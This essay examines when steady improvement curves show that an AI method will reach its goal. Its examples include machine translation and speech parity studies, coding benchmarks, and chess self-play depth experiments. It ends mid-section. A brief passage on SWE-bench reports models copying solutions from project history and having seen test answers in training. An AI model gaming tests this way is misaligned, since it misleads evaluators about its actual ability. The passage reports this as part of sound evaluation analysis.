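# Smooth returns to compute, data and effort as evidence that an AI method will reach its goal

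## What steady improvement can and cannot show

Many methods in artificial intelligence (AI) improve fairly steadily as their developers put in more computing power, data or effort. A chess program plays better when it searches further ahead. A speech recogniser makes fewer mistakes after training on more hours of recorded talk, and a translation program improves with more translated text. On a graph, such results often lie close to a smooth line. Extending that line to predict how much input a method needs to reach its builders' goal sometimes works, but the line can bend first, or the required input can cost more than anyone would pay.

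An *input* is whatever developers add to a method to improve it, such as computing power ("compute"), data or research effort. The *return* on an input is the improvement that follows a stated increase in it, usually a doubling or a tenfold increase. The *measure* is the number on the vertical axis of the graph, such as a rating or an error rate. The *target* is the value of the measure at which the goal counts as reached, and the *gap* is the distance from present performance to the target. When do smooth returns over the tested range give good reason to expect that the method will close the gap?

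### The first-step fallacy

The best-known warning on this subject concerns a first success rather than a curve. In the 1960s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, complained about researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time and then treated the rest as a technical exercise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported the complaint in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Bar-Hillel argued that the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. He called the mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step", now known as the "first-step fallacy".

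Any group that solves the easy cases first will make fast early progress, but that speed doesn't show how quickly it can solve the hard ones. Bar-Hillel saw this happen in machine translation. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes his account of the first year of that research, when workers quickly solved a large number of problems and came to feel that a working system was just around the corner. They had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were the hard ones.

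Dreyfus thought this diagnosis too kind because it still accepts that the researchers have the right approach and have only underestimated how far they have to go. He argued that before calling something even an easy first step, one needs a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology of AI papers, defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree was entitled to report "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". In his 1972 book, Dreyfus changed the goal to "reaching the moon". People now usually repeat a version in which the climber is a monkey. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes that version from Dreyfus's later writing, where he credits it to his brother Stuart,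 an engineer.

A man who climbs a tree to reach the moon does get nearer to it, but he has no reason to think that climbing can take him the rest of the way. The comparison doesn't help us decide which AI methods have the same limit. Dreyfus believed in 1965 that high-level chess needed a kind of global awareness that no amount of counting out moves could replace, but programs that relied on counting out moves later beat the world champion. Mitchell lists other achievements that people announced as first steps, including IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI went on to build far more capable models along the lines of GPT-3, while Watson had no comparable successors. When each system was announced, its success alone gave little indication of whether such progress would follow.

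### What a curve adds, and what it leaves open

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Most of its complaint is about competence and fairness, but Papert also objected that Dreyfus kept asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess. Papert answered that some computers can play chess to some degree, and that a sensible assessment has to ask how well, and on how large a machine. If a task really was beyond the computers of the first decade, would it still be beyond a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity? Papert added that anyone who watched the machines' performance would see steady progress.

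In effect, Papert was asking for a curve of performance against input, and such a curve does answer part of Bar-Hillel's complaint. Unlike a single success, measurements at several levels of input show the gain per doubling and whether successive gains are holding up or shrinking. Dividing the remaining gap by the gain per doubling gives a first estimate of how many more doublings would close it if the returns continued. Within the tested range, at least, one can also check Bar-Hillel's claim that the next step is bigger than the first.

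A method can improve steadily towards a goal it cannot reach. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the example of Mount Everest, since climbing it does bring a person closer to the moon. If a climber starts at sea level, gains 300 metres an hour and records the height every hour, the readings form a straight line. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away on average, so extending the line gives an arrival time of 146 years of climbing without rest. The readings and the arithmetic are correct, but the climber reaches the top of the mountain, at 8.8 kilometres, after about thirty hours and can climb no further.

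The summit corresponds to the *floor* of an error curve, an error rate that a method approaches but does not pass however much input its developers add. For scores that rise with improvement, the same limit is called a *ceiling*. A mountaineer can see the summit or find it on a map, but a developer usually has only the readings taken so far, and readings taken well short of the limit may show little sign of it.

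Even without a limit in the way, the price may be too high. Dreyfus allowed for this possibility alongside the tree. AI research, he wrote, might be moving along a continuum like velocity, where further acceleration costs more and more energy as one approaches the speed of light, or it might face a discontinuity, which calls for "entirely different techniques". The physics shows how differently the two cases behave. To bring an object to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about 1.3 times the energy locked up in its mass. For 99 per cent the figure is about 6, and for 99.9 per cent about 21. Nothing forbids 99.9 per cent, but somebody has to supply the energy. (The full speed of light is another matter, since no finite amount of energy would do, so a great deal depends on exactly where one puts the target.)

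A method can also improve smoothly and at an affordable cost on a measure that doesn't track its goal. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber imagined a Renaissance prize for human-powered flight. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and twenty-five years later all the entrants are still making springs. If the judges had scored the length of each hop, the scores might well have risen steadily without bringing anyone closer to flying.

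### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about an improvement curve are often defending different conclusions from it. The *method claim* is that the method would reach the goal with enough compute, data and effort, however much that takes. The *feasibility claim* is stronger: the method will reach the goal with amounts its developers can obtain. The *field claim* is only that researchers will reach the goal, by this method or another.

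The affordability claim implies the other two, but it can be false when they are true. Suppose a program's returns continue without a ceiling, but closing the remaining gap would take a trillion times the present compute. The method claim is then true, but the affordability claim is false for as long as compute stays near its present price. The field claim could be true or false, and this program's curve gives almost no information about it, because another method might start higher or climb faster.

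Dreyfus made the same distinction at the end of the 1965 paper. He pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, and that they had by then touched the moon. They got the gold only after they stopped working at the alchemists' level and turned to chemistry and then to the atomic nucleus. So the tree objection, where it is sound, counts against the method claim but not the field claim, and it does not justify predicting that a goal is out of reach altogether.

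When a field reaches a goal with a new method, supporters of the old method may count the success as theirs. They are sometimes partly right, because work on a method that cannot reach the goal may still teach people something they need. As a counterpart to its own warning, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* notes that researchers can waste effort on the real problem when a seemingly pointless related problem would have revealed the key pieces. This is a reason to value the old work, but it does not show that further improvement in the old method would have reached the goal.

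### Elo, word error rate and BLEU

Three measures recur in the cases of chess, speech recognition and machine translation.

The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength. Only differences on the scale have meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

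where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5. With a lead of 200 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from a hundred games. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent and a lead of 600 gives 97. A program that gains 200 points at every step is therefore improving steadily in Elo, while its extra winnings against one fixed opponent dwindle from 26 points in a hundred games to 15 and then to 6. The games are the same. The choice of measure decides whether the progress looks constant or fading.

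Word error rate, or WER, is the standard measure for speech recognition. A scoring program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, in whatever way gives the fewest errors, and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I). With N words spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the ship leaves the harbour at noon" and the machine writes "the ship leaves harbour at new moon". The machine has dropped "the", added "new" and replaced "noon" with "moon". Three errors against seven spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 43 per cent. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 per cent. All errors count equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

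BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human translation of the same text, the reference. For runs of one, two, three and four words, the scoring program finds the share of the machine's runs that also occur in the reference, and gives no credit for repeating a run more often than the reference does. These four shares are p₁ to p₄. The score is their geometric mean times a penalty B for short output:

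BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. If the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and the output is "the committee will meet on Monday morning", all 7 single words in the output match, as do 5 of the 6 pairs, 3 of the 5 triples and 1 of the 4 runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.59 and the penalty for being one word short is 0.87. BLEU is their product, 0.52, which people usually write as 52.

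If the machine instead writes "the committee will not meet again on Monday morning", it reverses the meaning but scores 60. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such errors in scoring partly cancel out, but the example shows how poorly the score can reflect what a reader of the translation cares about.

### The shapes a curve can take

Most of the curves below have one of three shapes. On a *log-linear curve*, each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the measure. On a *power law*, each doubling removes the same fraction of the error. On a *floored curve*, each doubling removes the same fraction of the error above a fixed floor and none of the error below it. The table uses invented numbers. Each doubling adds 60 points to the rating and cuts the power-law error by a fifth. In the last column, the floor is 12 per cent, and each doubling cuts the error above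 it by 30 per cent.

| Doublings of input | Total input | Log-linear rating | Power-law error (%) | Floored error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2000 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2060 | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2120 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 2240 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 2360 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 2480 | 6.7 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2600 | 4.3 | 12.8 |

The rating column looks the best because its gains never shrink from one doubling of input to the next. But the first 60 points took one extra unit of input, and the last 60, between the ninth doubling and the tenth, took 512. The column shows *diminishing returns*, a fall in the gain from each further equal step of input, if the steps are fixed amounts but not if they are doublings. A report of diminishing returns therefore has to state the step. A log-linear curve also cannot continue indefinitely on a measure with a natural limit.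 Error rates cannot go below zero and BLEU scores cannot go above 100, so a straight line on either must bend somewhere, while Elo has no such limit.

The two error columns are harder to tell apart. In both, the error falls by less with each doubling, so a shrinking drop does not prove that there is a floor. If the target is an error of 5 per cent, the power law reaches it by the tenth doubling, at about a thousand times the original input, while the floored method never does. Yet after two doublings the columns stand at 25.6 and 25.7. Given the ordinary scatter of real test results, a developer who had measured only that far could not tell which method they had.

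## Stating the goal on the same scale as the curve

Unlike the 5 per cent target in that example, real goals are usually first stated in words rather than numbers. In speech recognition and translation, the goal is nearly always to do "as well as a person". Before anyone can measure the gap, they have to find out how well a person does the job. People differ, and the same person does better with more time, more context or a colleague to check the work. "Human level" therefore covers a range of targets, and a method can be past the bottom of the range while still far from the top.

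### How many words do people get wrong?

The best-known early comparison comes from Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, who gathered the lowest published error rates for machines and for people on six collections of recorded speech. Five of the results are below. (The digit figures count whole strings of digits, and the others count single letters or words.)

| Material | Machine error (%) | Human error (%) | Ratio | Who supplied the human figure |
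|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, read aloud | 0.72 | 0.009 | 80 | Three listeners |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5 | 1.6 | 3 | Eight listeners, on harder recordings |
| Queries to a naval database | 3.6 | 0.1 | 36 | One listener |
| Business news, good microphone | 6.6 | 0.4 | 17 | Majority vote of three listeners |
| Telephone conversations | 43 | 4 | 11 | Court reporters and temporary staff |

People usually remember the result as "machines make ten times as many errors", a rough summary of ratios that run from 3 to 80. The human error rates were also measured in different ways. For the digits, the experimenters paid bonuses for accuracy and let listeners replay the recordings. They first played degraded versions to 26 people, then gave three listeners clean copies of only the 70 recordings that somebody had got wrong. For the business news, Lippmann used the committee's vote. Averaged over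 several microphones, the committee got 0.5 per cent of the words wrong and single listeners got 1.9 per cent, so the target changes by a factor of nearly four depending on which is used.

Speech researchers disagreed about how hard a tenfold gap would be to close. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique from the 1990s, introduced two papers whose authors thought that machines were only an order of magnitude behind and that incremental improvement would be enough. The critic thought the field needed a revolution in its thinking. The ratio alone can't settle the disagreement, because the input needed to close the gap depends on the curve. On the invented power law from the previous section, where each doubling of input removes a fifth of the error, cutting the error by a factor of 3 takes about five doublings, or some 30 times the input. A factor of 10 takes about 1,300 times the input,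 and a factor of 80 about 800,000 times.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still used the 4 per cent figure as the human baseline for telephone conversations, when its own system had reached an error rate of 8.0 per cent. But when Microsoft's speech team looked for the origin of the 4 per cent figure, they found only a reference to a "personal communication", so they measured the human error rate themselves.

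*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft measured the error rate of human transcribers before announcing that its system had reached parity with them. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription contractor every week, and one week the team added a standard set of test calls to the batch without comment. One person typed each transcript, and a second listened again and corrected it. Like the machine, they heard short segments from one side of the call. On the part of the test called Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, the transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9 per cent and the machine 5.8. On CallHome, where friends and relatives chat about anything, the rates were 11.3 and 11.0 per cent.

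IBM's researchers thought 5.9 per cent looked high compared with the older figure of 4 per cent and ran their own measurement, which Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Their contractor chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. The three worked independently, taking 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio, and a senior colleague then checked every transcript.

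| | Switchboard error (%) | CallHome error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM used the error rate of its best human transcriber as the target. Its machine was better than Microsoft's but missed that target on both parts of the test, and Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". The same machine beat Microsoft's human targets on both parts. On CallHome, its error rate was 1.0 points below Microsoft's target and 3.5 points above IBM's, so reaching IBM's target would mean removing a third of its remaining errors.

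Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the Microsoft team, give reasons for the difference in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). IBM's contractor knew about the experiment, its people made 12 to 18 listening passes in all, and IBM chose the winner by its score on the test itself. They also learned from the IBM team that the transcribers could hear whole conversations, which would help most when relatives chat about people and places unknown to a stranger. The errors fit this, since Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times.

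Both companies' measurements were sound. Microsoft measured the accuracy a customer gets from an ordinary transcription service, and IBM measured something closer to the best that careful people can do. A bigger team that could confer would probably do better still. Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort", and the answer depends on what the system is for. If a firm wants to replace its transcription contractor, the system only needs to match that contractor's accuracy.

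Saon and colleagues also worried that the machine might have learned the test speakers' voices, since 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine's error rate was higher on the other four, at 7.5 per cent against 5.9. But so was that of the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, at 7.7 against 6.0. Four speakers are a very small sample, but these results give no sign that the machine's score depended on familiar voices.

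Equal error totals can also come from different mistakes. On CallHome, Microsoft's machine mistook a hesitation ("uh") for an acknowledgement ("uh-huh") 45 times, and the transcribers did so 5 times. A speaker who says "uh" wants to keep talking, and one who says "uh-huh" wants the other person to go on. Confusing the two hardly matters in a written record of the call, but it could matter a lot in a machine that has to hold a conversation. WER counts it as one wrong word in both cases.

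### The argument over parity in translation

In translation, BLEU was unsuitable for stating the target, because a sentence has many correct translations and BLEU penalises those that differ from the reference it is given. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft, 2018) therefore stated its target in human ratings. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the machine's translations and those of a human translator. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best machine averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5, which was not a significant difference.

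The same experiment contained two other human targets. Google Translate output corrected by people scored 67.3, and the human translations that came with the test set scored 62.1. If the test set's translations had been the target, the machine would have been well past parity.

Under this definition, a worse experiment makes parity easier to reach, because having few or careless raters adds noise, and a difference hidden by noise counts as parity. Hassan and colleagues did collect a lot of ratings, at least 1,827 per system for the main result, and they repeated the evaluation on three further samples of sentences. The human translation scored higher than their best machine on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though none of the differences was statistically significant. These leads could be luck, but a modest real difference would produce much the same results.

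Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the same two sets of translations and changed both the raters and what they saw. They hired professional translators, put the human and machine versions in front of them unlabelled, and asked which one better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. Each translator judged some single sentences and some whole news articles. A later paper that brings together this re-test and a second one, by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, gives the full percentages:

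| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5 | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| Whole articles | 37.0 | 11.0 | 52.0 |

Translators preferred the machine's version of single sentences by 103 judgements to 86, a difference small enough to be due to chance, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They preferred the human version of whole articles by 104 to 74, which is statistically significant. Other translators, who saw only the English and judged which text was better written, preferred the human version even for single sentences (106 to 66), and by a wider margin for articles (99 to 44).

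Raters who read the whole article could see mistakes that may not be noticeable in any single sentence. In one six-sentence article, the human translator called a new app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", then "WeChat mobile", then "WeChat Move". The machine translated each sentence separately, so it had no record of the names it had already used. More training data might have helped it pick the right name each time, but would not have given it that record. Moving the target from sentences to articles therefore widened the gap and also added a requirement, consistency across sentences, that the method did not address.

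The second re-test, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), first examined where the test sentences came from. Microsoft had used 2,001 sentences from a public competition. Only half came from Chinese news. The other half came from English news that the competition's organisers had translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the half originally written in Chinese scored 13 per cent higher on one measure of vocabulary variety.

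Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 documents, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. They then used TrueSkill, a rating method like Elo, to turn 6,675 pairwise judgements into a single rating for each of the three.

| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft's machine | Significant difference? |
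|---|---|---|---|
| First written in English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| First written in Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, other bilinguals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The human lead disappears on text that had already been translated once, and it is widest when professionals judge news originally written in Chinese. Two professionals are a small sample, and they agreed with each other only modestly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement among the other bilinguals was about half that. Still, both re-tests support the conclusion that in 2018 the machine had reached the target of satisfying crowd workers on mixed, isolated sentences, but not that of satisfying professional translators on Chinese articles.

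### When the measure and the quality part company

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually plot something easier to measure. For neural networks, the easiest choice is the cross-entropy loss, or just the *loss*. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of the output. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that a human translator wrote. The loss is 0.69 if p is always 0.5, and 0.22 if p is always 0.8.

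Loss tends to give beautifully smooth curves. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–German models at Google that ranged from about 90 million to more than 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. With N_e and N_d parameters in the two parts, and M_e and M_d the corresponding sizes in a baseline model, the loss followed

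L = α × (M_e / N_e)^a × (M_d / N_d)^b + L∞

where α, a and b are fitted constants and L∞ is the floor. The team fitted this formula to models in which only one part grew, and then used it to predict the loss of models in which both parts grew, including some larger than any in the fit. The predictions accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation. It would be hard to ask for a better-behaved curve.

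The team then computed BLEU for the same models, and the result depended on which language the test sentences were first written in. When they were first written in the output language and translated to get the input, BLEU rose steadily as the loss fell. When they were first written in the input language, the loss kept falling in larger models, but BLEU stopped rising and then got worse. BLEURT, another automatic score for translation quality, behaved the same way.

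One possible reason is that translations made for a test are simpler and less varied than natural writing, so a fairly small model can predict them well. On those tests, a model 2.5 times the baseline's size was within 0.05 of the floor, while tests with natural text on the output side needed a model 11 times the baseline's size. The fall in BLEU is harder to explain. Ghorbani and colleagues ruled out excessive training as the cause, but they used the same settings for the procedure that picks the final wording in every model. They had tuned those settings for the baseline, which may have made the larger models' translations worse. BLEU and BLEURT could also both be biased against good translations that differ from the reference.

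Whatever the cause, the problem occurs with text originally written in the input language, which is what people usually give a translation program. A developer who stated the target as a loss would have seen smooth progress towards it while both quality scores fell.

### When the test has a ceiling of its own

A test can also stop measuring improvement while the method is still improving, because some of the test's answers are wrong or arguable. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective record apart from what human transcribers write down, so its word error rate measures disagreement with those transcribers. Both papers from the Microsoft team cite a study of similar calls in which careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the words, and quick ones on 9.6 per cent. To reach a target of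 1 per cent on such a test, a machine would have to reproduce one group of transcribers' guesses.

A recent case from programming has better numbers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task gives an AI model a real problem report from an open-source project, and the model has to change the project's code to pass tests it cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

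Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem report didn't mention. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests checked for fixes that nobody had asked for.

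The audit found faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, and all the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. On those assumptions, the best models were about 3 points from the ceiling, and their slow progress reflected faults in the test rather than limits of the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks are faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95 per cent and leave a gap of 9 to 14 points. A forecast of when models would reach the ceiling therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used.

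Scores can rise above such a ceiling if models have seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not ask for, along with the software version that introduced it. The tasks and their solutions were public, and the model had evidently seen some of them in training. Above the ceiling, a rising curve therefore partly reflects how much the models have seen of the solutions.

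OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The day after the recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. In many of them the tests barely checked the required function, and in one the program had to treat "is not one of" as "is one of" to pass. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

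The ceiling on the coding test depends on how many tests reject right answers, so those faults have to be counted separately. Subtracting all the broken tests, roughly 30 percent, gives a ceiling of 70 percent, which is too low because "broken" also includes tests that are too easy. The best models had already passed 70 percent, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history. Faults that accept wrong answers raise scores all along the curve and can make a method look closer to its target than it is.

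### Setting the target

A developer with a curve and a goal in words can get from one to the other in five steps.

1. Describe the job, with its material and its user. "Transcribe family phone calls as well as our present contractor" is specific enough to test, and "human-level speech recognition" is not.
2. Measure people on that material, with the time, context and checking that the job allows. If it is unclear how much effort to allow, keep a low and a high figure.
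3. Audit a random sample of the test, including items that the method gets right. Count the items that reject good answers and those that accept bad ones. If the target lies beyond the test's own limit, get a better test before making any forecast.
4. Take outputs from several points on the curve and have qualified people compare them without knowing which is which, in units as long as the user will read. If their preferences stop following the measure at some point, don't extend the curve past it.
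5. Subtract present performance from the target, once for each figure kept in step 2, and work out the cost of both gaps. When the low figure is already behind the method and the high one is many doublings away, the choice of target will affect the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

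## Measuring the return to one input: chess programs at different search depths

To estimate how much more of an input it needs to close a gap, a developer has to measure the return on that input while keeping everything else the same. Chess programs suit this kind of experiment unusually well because anyone can change how much a program searches before each move with a setting, and the opponent can be a copy of the same program. Programmers have run the experiment since the early 1980s. For almost twenty years, each extra step of search appeared to add about 200 Elo points, but nobody had played enough games to tell whether the gain was constant or changed with depth.

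### How a chess program searches

A classical chess program starts by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a set depth. Depth is measured in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one player. At the end of each line, the program scores the position with a formula called the evaluation function, which counts the pieces and adjusts for things like an exposed king. It then works backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

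A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a plain search of four plies ends in 35⁴ positions, about 1.5 million, and a fifth ply raises that to 53 million. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. If one move keeps the game level, and the first reply to a second move wins the program's queen, the program can drop the second move without looking at any other replies. When a program tries the best moves first, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 6, instead of 35. For Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, a common estimate is that each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5.

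Later programs cut unpromising lines short and follow others further. They also search in rounds, first to depth one, then to depth two and so on. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) therefore distinguishes a true fixed depth, where every line has the same length, from a fixed *iteration* depth, where the program stops after a set round. "Depth 12" usually means the second, and such a search covers only some of the positions within 12 plies.

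### Belle against Belle

In a self-play match, two copies of a program play each other and one of them searches a ply deeper. They use the same evaluation function, the same openings and the same amount of memory, so any difference in the score comes from the extra ply or from luck. If the deeper copy scores a share w of the points, the Elo formula turned round gives its lead:

d = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

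Thompson published the first such experiment in 1982. When Belle searched four plies against three, the deeper copy took 16 points out of 20, a lead of 241. Five plies against four brought 14½ points, a lead of 168. Over all five matches the average was 246. Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years, and Heinz collected their results:

| Program | Year | Depths (plies) | Games per match | Average gain per ply (Elo) |
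|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3 to 8 | 20 | +246 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4 to 9 | 20 | +217 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4 to 9 | 16 | +195 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 4 to 9 | 16 | +232 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3 to 9 | 20 | +228 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3 to 9 | 80 | about +200 |

Two more teams gave one copy of their program extra speed or time instead of extra depth. Zugzwang gained an average of 109 rating points per doubling of speed over nine doublings, and TechMate gained 156 per doubling of time.

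Almost everyone expected the gain to shrink at greater depths, and there were hints that it did. The gain fell slightly from six plies onwards in Belle's second series and in Hitech's. But The Turk's deeper copies did better and better from six plies up, which suggested the opposite.

### How many games does it take?

Heinz thought that none of these hints meant anything, because the matches were too short. He estimates the standard error of a score w from n games as

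s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

and the true value should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95 times in a hundred. For Belle's 14½ points out of 20, w is 0.725 and s is √(0.725 × 0.275 / 20), or 0.10. The true score could be anywhere from 53 to 92 per cent, which corresponds to a lead between about 20 and 425 Elo points. So the apparent drop from 241 to 168 is no evidence of a drop at all. Even with The Turk's 80 games, a measured gain of 200 has a range of roughly 120 to 307.

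Detecting a trend is harder still, because it means comparing two uncertain numbers. Suppose an extra ply adds 200 rating points at one depth and 150 at another, so the deeper copy should score 76 per cent in the first match and 70 per cent in the second. With 20 games in each match, the chance of finding a statistically significant drop is about 6 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 970 games per match, close to Heinz's own rule of at least 1,000.

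Heinz's verdict that the old experiments gave no confident figures is a bit too harsh, because the errors of separate matches partly cancel in an average. By the same formula, the average of Belle's first five matches has a range of about 160 to 330 points per ply. Thompson had good evidence that an extra ply was worth a lot, but almost none about whether the sixth ply was worth less than the fifth.

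The same mistake is easy to make with far more games. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) used self-play to compare ten chess openings, with 290 games for each at each strength setting. When they simulated studies of that size, with true win rates that typically differed by about three percentage points, the opening that came first was actually the best in only 44 per cent. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest program of recent years, advise that measuring Elo differences accurately at its level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

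### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz then ran the experiment at a size that could answer the question. He used Fritz 6, a commercial program that anyone could buy, so that others could repeat the work. First he checked the opening book by playing the 8-ply version against itself 2,500 times. White scored 51.4 per cent, so the openings were fair. In the real matches each opening served for two games, with colours reversed for the second. Both copies had 32 megabytes of memory for storing positions, and Heinz turned off the program's learning functions. The seven matches came to 14,650 games:

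| Depths (plies) | Games | Deeper copy won (%) | Drawn (%) | Deeper copy lost (%) | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2 | 30.5 | 13.3 | +159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8 | 35.5 | 9.7 | +169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 11.0 | +137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 11.0 | +118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3 | 48.5 | 10.2 | +112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5 | 51.3 | 10.2 | +101 |
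| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 11.9 | +84 |

The gain peaked at 169 points for the seventh ply, then fell with every further ply, reaching 84 for the twelfth. The last four gains were smaller than the first two at 95 per cent confidence. Heinz added that the gain could still have been constant within each of those two groups, though he thought this very unlikely.

Heinz's formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats every game as a win or a loss, and draws make scores vary less. If W is the share of wins, D the share of draws and w the average score per game, the standard error over n games is √((W + D/4 − w²) / n). For the last match this gives 0.010 instead of Heinz's 0.015. The range for the gain of 84 is then about 70 to 99, and the range for the gain of 118 at nine plies is about 108 to 128. So, if the games were independent, the return was still falling between nine plies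 and twelve. Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000 games and again found that the gain fell from 169 to 84.

### Do more draws mean a ceiling?

The deeper-searching copy of Fritz lost about 11 per cent of its games at almost every depth. As depth increased, draws replaced wins, rising from 30 per cent of games to 52 per cent.

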